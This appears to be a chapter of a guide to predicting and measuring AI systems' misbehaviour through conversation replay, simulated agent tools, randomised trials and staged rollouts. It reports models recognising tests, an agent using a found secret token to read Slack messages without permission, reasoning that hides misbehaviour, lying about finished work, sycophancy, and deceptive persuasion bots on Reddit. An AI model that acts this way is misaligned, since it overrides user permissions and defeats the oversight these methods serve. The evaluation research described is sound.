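A forecast can fail because the simulated set-up differs from the live service, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was live and then had it replay its own conversations. The model and the messages were now the same as in live use, so apart from chance, any difference in the rates had to come from the set-up. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same set-up. That difference came from the messages. The two errors multiply:

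$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{live rate}} = \frac{\text{replay of own conversations}}{\text{live rate}} \times \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{replay of own conversations}}$$

Suppose the live rate is 30 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast was 12. The replay set-up lowered the estimate by a factor of 3, and using older messages raised it by a factor of 1.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5.

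The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search in April doesn't return the same results as one in January. This may have contributed to the error on calculator hacking, which depends on the browser.

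The messages mattered somewhat, but less, probably because people asked successive versions of ChatGPT for similar things. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The team concludes that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

By July the set-up's median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. OpenAI measured this by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations.

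### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test and then misbehave in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A model could also behave worse in a test than in use, if it is careless because it thinks nothing is at stake.

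Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. In each of six groups of ordinary evaluations, it correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100%. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled were often from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

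Asking a model whether a transcript looks like a test doesn't show whether the model was thinking about tests when it replied. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. Someone answering a question on the forum page for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the simulated figure was lower because tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspicious.

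These results remove one major objection to testing models before release, at least for ordinary chat. Replayed conversations look real because nearly all of their text comes from actual conversations.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the files and services it uses will have changed by the time anyone replays the session. Recreating their original state exactly is often infeasible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

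Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated ending for the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

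The team then gave the simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This judge could not tell the endings apart, though a better one might.

The original session is less useful when the candidate acts differently, because the simulator then has to make up whatever the records lack, such as the refund agent's missing photograph.

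OpenAI has used the method for later releases. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored the model's use inside the company and found a similar increase. This is a valuable check on a forecast for agents, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

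OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. A monitor flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

However, in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but this filter can't remove tasks where Astra noticed the simulation without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did.

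OpenAI considers the realism judge more informative than the 0.76% figure, because several models produced the original sessions. The judge chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time. But the comparison between Astra and Sol used the same tasks, so the mix of models in the original sessions can't explain the difference between the two. The close match between simulated and real conversations for GPT-5.2 may therefore not extend to newer models working as agents.

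### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error in the forecasts was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

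That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the predictions were much less accurate for some behaviours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. In about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled, the user had written only one or two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

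Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that everyday chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or equally that Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

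### What one replayed reply leaves out

Each test stops after a single reply (for agents, this can include many tool calls), and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. If the candidate gradually encouraged a user's delusion over 30 messages, replay would never show the whole process. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, perhaps because most of the faults they track can appear in any single reply. This finding is less reassuring for agents that work for hours. After pausing the internal release of a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should reflect how long real sessions last.

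For some mental-health risks, OpenAI also runs long conversations with simulated users who are deliberately difficult. These conversations can show how problems build up, but not how often they happen, because the simulated users aren't typical.

Replay also can't show how people will adapt to the new model, because the stored messages come from people who knew what the old one could do. If a new model can book flights, few old conversations will include requests to do so, and its booking mistakes won't appear in the forecast. The GPT-5 releases were fairly small steps, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

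Detecting very rare failures takes far more conversations than anyone is likely to replay. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. At the shop's 12,000 requests a day, a failure that rare would still occur about every 17 days. That might be tolerable for a wrong refund but not for a leak of the customer list.

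Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. OpenAI's LASER sampling method could help because it searches for the conversations most worth evaluating. Neither approach would help with a failure that no stored conversation could trigger.

The grader's mistakes are harder to notice, because the check after release uses the same grader. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies contain a lie, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one honest reply in 10,000. It will report about 20 lies per 100,000 before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate although half the flags are false. If a new model then halved the number of lies, the reported rate would fall by only a quarter. OpenAI acknowledges that a relatively high share of the flags from its grader for fabricated facts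 are false. Several graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they will miss more deception if models' reasoning becomes less revealing, as Astra's already has.

### A developer judging its own model

OpenAI supplied nearly everything in the study, including the private conversations, the candidate models, the graders, the tool simulator and the judge of its realism. The team registered its forecasts in advance, which was a real safeguard, and published results that did not favour its method. After seeing the outcomes, it also corrected two errors in the analysis that had made the simulation look better than it was. But no outside group appears to have repeated the study with another company's private conversations.

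OpenAI also does not yet have a record of checked forecasts. It could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It has promised to make such checks a priority. Until it completes one, GPT-5.4 remains the best test of the method on ChatGPT, and in that test the forecasts did slightly worse than a prediction of "no change".

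Sheahan and Carroll recognise that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when it ranks competing models. They repeated their ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check would not reveal a bias that both judges share. A judge from another company would be a better test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't reliably judge the leading developers' safety claims, and that publishing more information can't fully solve this because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Outside testers often have to rely on invented scenarios, which models more easily recognise as tests. When the safety organisation Apollo Research tested Astra, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour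 it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin independent assessments inside the company. If they get access to the conversations and the forecasts, they could rerun the check after a release with their own graders.

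## How do randomised switches between policies measure cause and effect?

A random toggle sends each request randomly to the agent or to staff, and the decision then takes effect. This shows how customers respond to the agent's decisions, which replay and shadow mode can't do. If customers served by the agent come back less often than those served by staff, the agent is the cause, unless the difference is due to chance.

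### What the lot does

Unlike the supervisor in the informal trial, a lot ignores everything about the request. On average, it gives both groups the same share of hard cases, dishonest customers and doctored photographs, including anything nobody thought to record. The agent's group is then a random sample of all requests, and its average outcome estimates what would happen if the agent decided everything. The same is true of the staff's group, so the effect of switching is the difference in means:

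$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{\text{agent}} - \bar Y_{\text{staff}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

Here p₁ and p₀ are the error rates of the agent and the staff, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of requests they decided. Suppose that in one day at 5% exposure the agent gets 102 of 600 requests wrong and staff get 1,254 of 11,400 wrong. The error rates are 17% and 11%, so the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The true effect is probably between 3 and 9 points. By chance, the agent may still have received a few too many hard requests that day, but the standard error allows for this.

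The shop has to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned. If the agent times out on 100 of its 600 requests and staff finish them, those 100 still belong to the agent's group. Dropping them would let difficulty confound the comparison again. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of switching to the agent, including its time-outs.

Randomisation also only helps with outcomes that somebody measures. For example, OpenAI's A/B test of a 2025 update to GPT-4o showed good results, even though the update had made the model sycophantic.

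### How many cases are enough?

Suppose staff make harmful errors on 1% of requests, and the shop wants to know if the agent would raise this to 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two are equally good. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With groups of equal size, each needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0247}{0.005^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

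The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With an even split, the shop would receive the 15,400 requests it needs in about 31 hours, but exposure would be 50%. At 5% exposure, the staff's group is so large that its error rate is almost exact, and the agent's group needs only about 4,800 requests, which takes eight days. The shop must then wait for the bank disputes before it counts the errors. The calculation assumes it counts them once, at the end, because checking the data repeatedly produces more false alarms.

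Small differences take far more requests to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 requests in each group. Detecting a doubling in disasters from one in 100,000 requests to two would take about 2.4 million in each group, which in total is more than a year of the shop's business. A randomised trial is therefore a poor way to look for very rare harms, and caps on what the agent can do protect against them better.

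### What should the lot assign?

The lot can assign single requests, but it can also assign people, sites, periods of time or starting dates.

| What the lot assigns | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Each case** | One decision has no bearing on the next | The same person may meet both policies |
| **Each person** | People come back, or the system remembers them | Fewer independent units than cases |
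| **Each site or member of staff** | The system changes how people work | Few units, so the groups may differ by chance |
| **Each period (switchback)** | Cases share a queue, a budget or stock | Effects spill over into the next period |
| **Each site's starting date (stepped introduction)** | Every site will get the system anyway | Other changes over time can look like an effect |

Assigning each request separately to staff or the agent gives the shop the most precise estimate for a given budget. But if staff refuse a customer who then writes again and gets the agent, the agent's result partly reflects the staff's refusal. Assigning each customer permanently to one policy solves this.

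If the agent only advised staff, the shop would do better to assign staff members. Somebody who has seen the agent's advice all morning can't forget it in the afternoon. But requests handled by the same person tend to turn out alike, so each one adds less information. With m requests per person, the trial needs more requests by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike one person's requests are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Even at ρ = 0.01, one staff member's requests can never provide more information than 100 independent requests, however long the trial lasts. A trial with 100 staff could therefore never provide as much information as the 15,400 independent requests it needs. With 200 staff, each would have to handle about 340 requests, or 68,000 in all.

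A switchback suits requests that share a queue. Suppose customers normally wait six hours for an answer from staff. If the agent takes half of the requests, the queue shrinks and the staff's customers wait only one hour. Comparing the two groups would then miss most of the time the agent saves. In a switchback, the shop randomly assigns all of each day's requests to either the agent or staff. It excludes data from the first hours after each change, while the old queue clears. Each day counts as one unit, so four weeks provide only 28 units, even though the shop receives 336,000 requests. The agent also handles every request while it is on, so the shop could lose up to €20,000 an hour under the €40 cap.

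In a stepped introduction, the shop might have twelve national branches and randomly choose two to start using the agent each month. Each month, it compares the branches that have started with those still waiting. If it only compared each branch before and after, it would credit the agent with the effects of anything else that changed, such as the end of the Christmas rush. This design is sensible when the shop can train only two branches at a time, because some branches have to wait anyway. It is a bad choice if the agent may well be harmful, because the plan ends with every branch using it.

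### When fraudsters compare notes

All these estimates assume that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. It happens in refund fraud, for example, because fraudsters tell each other which requests pass.

Suppose staff pay a tenth of false claims and the agent would pay three tenths. As fraudsters notice their chances improving, they send more.

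| Situation | False claims a day | Paid by staff | Paid by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 200 | 20 | none |
| Trial with an even split | 500 | 25 | 75 |
| Agent decides everything | 1,000 | none | 300 |

In the trial, each policy decides half of the requests, and the agent pays 75 false claims a day while staff pay 25. The shop doubles both figures and concludes that the agent would pay 100 more false claims a day than staff if it handled every request. The actual increase after a full launch is 280. Random assignment worked correctly, but the extra fraud reached both groups, so the staff's results no longer show what would happen without the agent. At 5% exposure, the fraudsters' success rate would rise only from 10% to 11%, and they might not notice the change until the launch.

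The shop can reduce this problem by assigning policies to whole countries, if fraudsters mostly swap tips with others in their own country. It should then count false payments per customer instead of per request, because the policy also affects how many requests come in. The trial has to last long enough for tips to spread. With perhaps twenty countries, the estimate will be rough, but still more useful than a precise estimate of the wrong effect.

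### Testing the parts together

The shop can also put toggles on parts of the agent, such as its memory, a tool or a new prompt. Two changes may be harmless alone and harmful together, so testing each part separately does not show that it is safe to switch on everything that passes.

Suppose the shop wants to let the agent keep notes about customers and use a payment tool. For each customer, the shop randomly assigns the agent neither feature, one or both. The table shows harmful replies per 10,000.

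| | No payment tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 10 | 11 |
| **Memory** | 11 | 30 |

The agent produces 10 harmful replies with neither memory nor the payment tool, and 11 with either one alone. If the effects added up, having both would produce 12. The actual number is 30, so the interaction is 30 − 11 − 11 + 10 = 18. For example, a customer might falsely tell the agent that a manager has approved a refund. An agent with only memory can store this claim but can't pay, while an agent with only the payment tool no longer has the claim by the next request. An agent with both may pay the refund next week because it stored the claim.

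Separate tests would almost certainly miss this. Detecting the rise from 10 to 11 would take about 1.6 million requests in each group, and anyone running a smaller test would probably conclude that each change is safe. A joint test, called a factorial design, can detect the interaction with about 15,000 requests for each of the four combinations, which is five days of requests.

The average effect in a factorial test is easy to misread. Memory adds one harmful reply without the tool and 19 with it, so its average effect is 10, which is wrong for both versions of the agent. The shop should look at the results for the combination it intends to launch.

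Ten toggles have 1,024 combinations, so a day's requests would give each combination about twelve cases. The shop can still set each toggle independently at random and examine the toggles in pairs, since each of a pair's four combinations would get about 3,000 requests a day. There are 45 pairs, so at the 5% level the shop should expect about two false alarms. Some harms may also occur only when three changes are made at once. The shop therefore needs to test the exact combination it chooses against the present policy in a separate trial.

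### AI in breast screening

One of the largest randomised trials of an AI system tested it on mammograms in Sweden's breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to two groups. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every image. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each image and helped them detect cancers.

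The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. AI met that criterion because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, was entirely below 1.20.

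ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is too strong, because the interval includes no reduction at all. Even in a trial of this size, the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, the trial would have needed nearly 590,000 women in each group.

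The evidence for other benefits is better. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of significance. The AI also cut their reading workload by 44%. The trial is therefore good evidence for replacing one of two radiologists on many images, but it did not test AI reading alone, because at least one radiologist read every image.

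### Risk scores in bail hearings

Many US judges see a computed risk score when they decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to be released before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses age and criminal history to predict who will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number was even. This is nearly as good as random assignment, since prosecutors could not see or change the numbers in advance.

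Interim data covered 1,891 cases. Without the score, judges released 705 of 943 people without cash bail, or 74.8%. With it, they released 705 of 948, or 74.4%. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision in the same data with the score's recommendation. The two matched in 69.9% of cases when judges couldn't see the score and 75.5% when they could. The score had moved some decisions towards release and others towards bail, and these changes cancelled out in the average.

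However, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often judges misjudged who would offend or fail to appear. The trial of advice also allowed them to estimate a range for how the score would have performed alone. Following the score alone would probably have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which supersede the interim ones. Among people with a high score of 5 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 28% with the score and 27% without it, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

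Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations: the score distinguished poorly between high and low risk in this county, and bail itself may hardly affect what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have made little difference. An operator could learn this from a randomised trial but not from the score's accuracy.

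The same judges decided cases with and without the score, so they may have learned to guess it when it was missing, which would make its effect look smaller. A second trial, in Utah, had the same weakness but assigned each defendant permanently to one group, even after a new arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from that trial. Judges demanded cash bail although the score favoured release in 52.7% of cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what a person would do under each possible decision, since an ordinary risk score predicts only what happens without intervention.

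Other evidence on such tools is similar. Dyevre (2026) reviews it in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Language models in live service

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, and the clinician can ignore it. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya, 52 to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

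The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms and needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither result shows a clear effect, since the adjusted odds could plausibly be anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

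The two results probably differ because only 103 people were randomly assigned, and they were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison partly measures differences between clinics, just as the shop's informal trial partly measured difficulty. The adjusted figure seems more trustworthy, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI.

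The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to detect an effect of this size. The team had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

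The toggle also failed briefly when a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits before the team corrected it. Anyone running a toggle should therefore log both the policy randomly assigned to each request and the policy that actually decided it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, reported more favourable results. It compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. However, the share of patients who later said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly (3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other). In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, experts also preferred the notes and treatment plans written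 with AI. Better notes may well lead to healthier patients, but neither study has shown this.

Korom and colleagues' study supports the decision to randomise clinicians instead of patients. The share of AI-group visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. If patients had been randomised, clinicians would have used that knowledge with patients in the control group too.

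A long trial in normal use can also produce a very different result from a short, artificial one. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points. Earlier evidence came largely from openly persuasive conversations, which people can avoid in ordinary use.

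### How rarely do such trials happen?

Medical researchers routinely run trials, but they seldom randomise their studies of AI systems, and they test very few systems that act autonomously. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 AI studies in the ClinicalTrials.gov register. Only 30.5% were randomised. Another 3,259 studies tested a model on past data, and 1,802 were silent trials.

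Only 184 studies, about 2%, involved systems that could change a treatment without a person approving each step. In 125 of these, the system controlled blood sugar in people with diabetes. The other 59 covered the rest of medicine, and one of them randomises patients to either an experienced anaesthetist or a learning algorithm that sets the sedative dose by itself.

Rokach also reports that there are almost no prospective tests of generative AI. New studies of AI that processes text rose from 36 in 2018 to 252 in 2025, but that category includes much older technology. The register probably misses some language-model tests, because hospitals can run them as quality improvement without registering them.

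Many of the registered studies are also small. The median study has 193 participants. If they are split evenly between two groups, that is enough to detect a rise in harm from 10% to 25%, but not a smaller rise.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on people?

Many people dislike the idea of an organisation deciding at random how to treat them. In 16 studies, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked 5,873 people about hypothetical decisions (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). In one, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist prints it on their badges, hangs it on posters, or runs an experiment that assigns patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. For a decision about self-driving cars, 28% objected to the experiment, compared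 with 12% and 19% for the two policies.

In the four studies where the researchers coded comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment objected that nobody had been asked or told. Fewer than 1% made the same objection to a policy that was imposed on everyone, also without asking.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think people object to the policies being tested rather than to the experiment. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a trial that serves one or the other. The researchers reanalysed seven of Meyer and colleagues' nine scenarios and compared the experiment with each person's less-liked policy. The ratings were almost equal, at 3.48 and 3.44. The comparison required some guesswork because nobody in the original studies had rated both policies.

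In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied that some people object to an experiment even when they approve of both options. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute a study by Mazar and colleagues that reproduced the original finding but did not see it in six altered versions. The aversion seems real in some situations, but nobody yet knows how general it is.

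*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* raises the serious moral objection that random assignment treats people in the same position differently. If two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify giving money to only one of them. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some of those left out felt wronged.

The usual reply is that choosing by lot is fair while informed people don't know which option is better. That argument doesn't work well for cash, since money is clearly better than no money. It works for the refund agent only while the question is open. If shadow mode has already shown that the agent refuses far more honest customers than staff do, the shop can't claim to be uncertain and should fix the agent before randomising.

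A second reply is that the alternative to a trial is often an untested change for everyone. If the agent raises harmful errors from 1% to 1.5%, the trial causes about 39 extra errors in total, while an untested launch causes 60 a day. Organisations face pressure to launch anyway. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase them in for study. This is a strong argument for testing, but it justifies a trial only when the organisation could ethically have made the change without one.

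An experiment on Reddit failed that test. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI bots in a debating forum to see if they could change people's minds. The bots posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities that included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking them but argued that the subject's importance justified it, eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reported.

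The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's advice was not binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers decided not to publish their results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning.

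Bots that pose as assault survivors would deceive people just as much if they answered everyone, so randomisation was not the main wrong here. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but defend open experiments in the public interest. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst thinks research participants must be told about even low risks.

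Researchers can ask for consent without spoiling a trial. In the Kenyan clinics, patients and clinicians gave written consent. Patients knew that an AI tool might assist, but not which group they were in. When a trial compares ordinary treatments, Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site on research methods, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking them to help find out. Online platforms, by contrast, rarely even tell users about A/B tests. When telling people beforehand would distort the result, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to them afterwards.

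The refund shop has no such excuse, because telling customers that an AI agent may decide their request wouldn't ruin the test. It could let them choose to have only staff handle their request, and let any customer appeal to a person. It should offer the choice before it randomly assigns customers to the agent or to staff. If it asked only those assigned to the agent, wary customers would leave that group while similar customers stayed in the staff group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Asking beforehand avoids this, but the result would apply only to customers willing to deal with an agent, who may be easier to please than the rest.

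## How fast should a new system be given more cases?

The shop can safely give the agent more cases about as fast as it can find out whether the earlier ones went wrong. At each step of a staged rollout, the shop compares the agent's results with the staff's and uses a rule it wrote beforehand to decide whether to increase the agent's share of cases, keep it the same, or return to a smaller one.

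*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from the ride-hailing company Uber of a rollout in five one-day steps.

| Day | New version | Comparison group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 | 100% | none | none |

At 5%, the shop might go back if the agent clearly makes more harmful errors than staff, or if the agent ever tries to pay more than €40. The shop might advance once it is confident that the agent's harmful error rate is at most one percentage point above that of staff. Otherwise it stays at 5%. Holding matters because a quiet day at 1% exposure covers only 120 requests, so the lack of an alarm may just mean the sample was too small to trigger one.

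Spotify's *phased rollout*, a guide on the company's product site, recommends raising exposure in separate steps, because a continuous rise can carry on without anyone deciding that it should. The steps vary with the risk. A low-risk change, such as a small change of wording, might go from 5% to 50% to 100% in three days.

The shop can loosen other limits besides the agent's share of requests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also suggests limiting which users an updated agent serves, which tools and data it may use, and how long it may run. It seems wise to loosen one limit at a time. If the shop doubles the agent's share of requests on the day it adds a new tool, it won't know which change caused any trouble.

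### Limiting harm or measuring an effect?

Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, call the steps of a rollout below 50% of cases the risk-mitigation stage and the step at 50% the effect-estimation stage. A day at 50% gives the shop an estimate more than twice as precise as a day at 5%. But if the agent is paying every fraudster, it will also pay ten times as many of them that day.

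For either purpose, the shop needs a comparison group from the same days, since a before-and-after comparison would mix the agent's effect with the effects of anything else that changed. Even with such a group, combining results from days when the agent handled different shares of requests can mislead. Suppose the agent and staff both get 10% of decisions wrong on an ordinary day and 20% during a sale, when requests are harder. Each day has 12,000 requests, and the agent handles 5% of them on the ordinary day and 50% on the sale day. Over the two days it makes 1,260 errors in 6,600 decisions, or 19.1%, while staff make 2,340 in 17,400, or 13.4%. The agent seems much worse only because most of its requests came from the sale. Uber avoids this by keeping the two groups the same size at every step. The shop could also compare the groups within each day and then average the differences.

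### How many clean decisions are enough?

For rare, serious failures, the shop may have to judge the agent by a record with no failures in it. It can use the same 95% limit as in shadow mode, about 3/n after n clean requests. If the agent fails independently with probability p on each request, the chance of no failure in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

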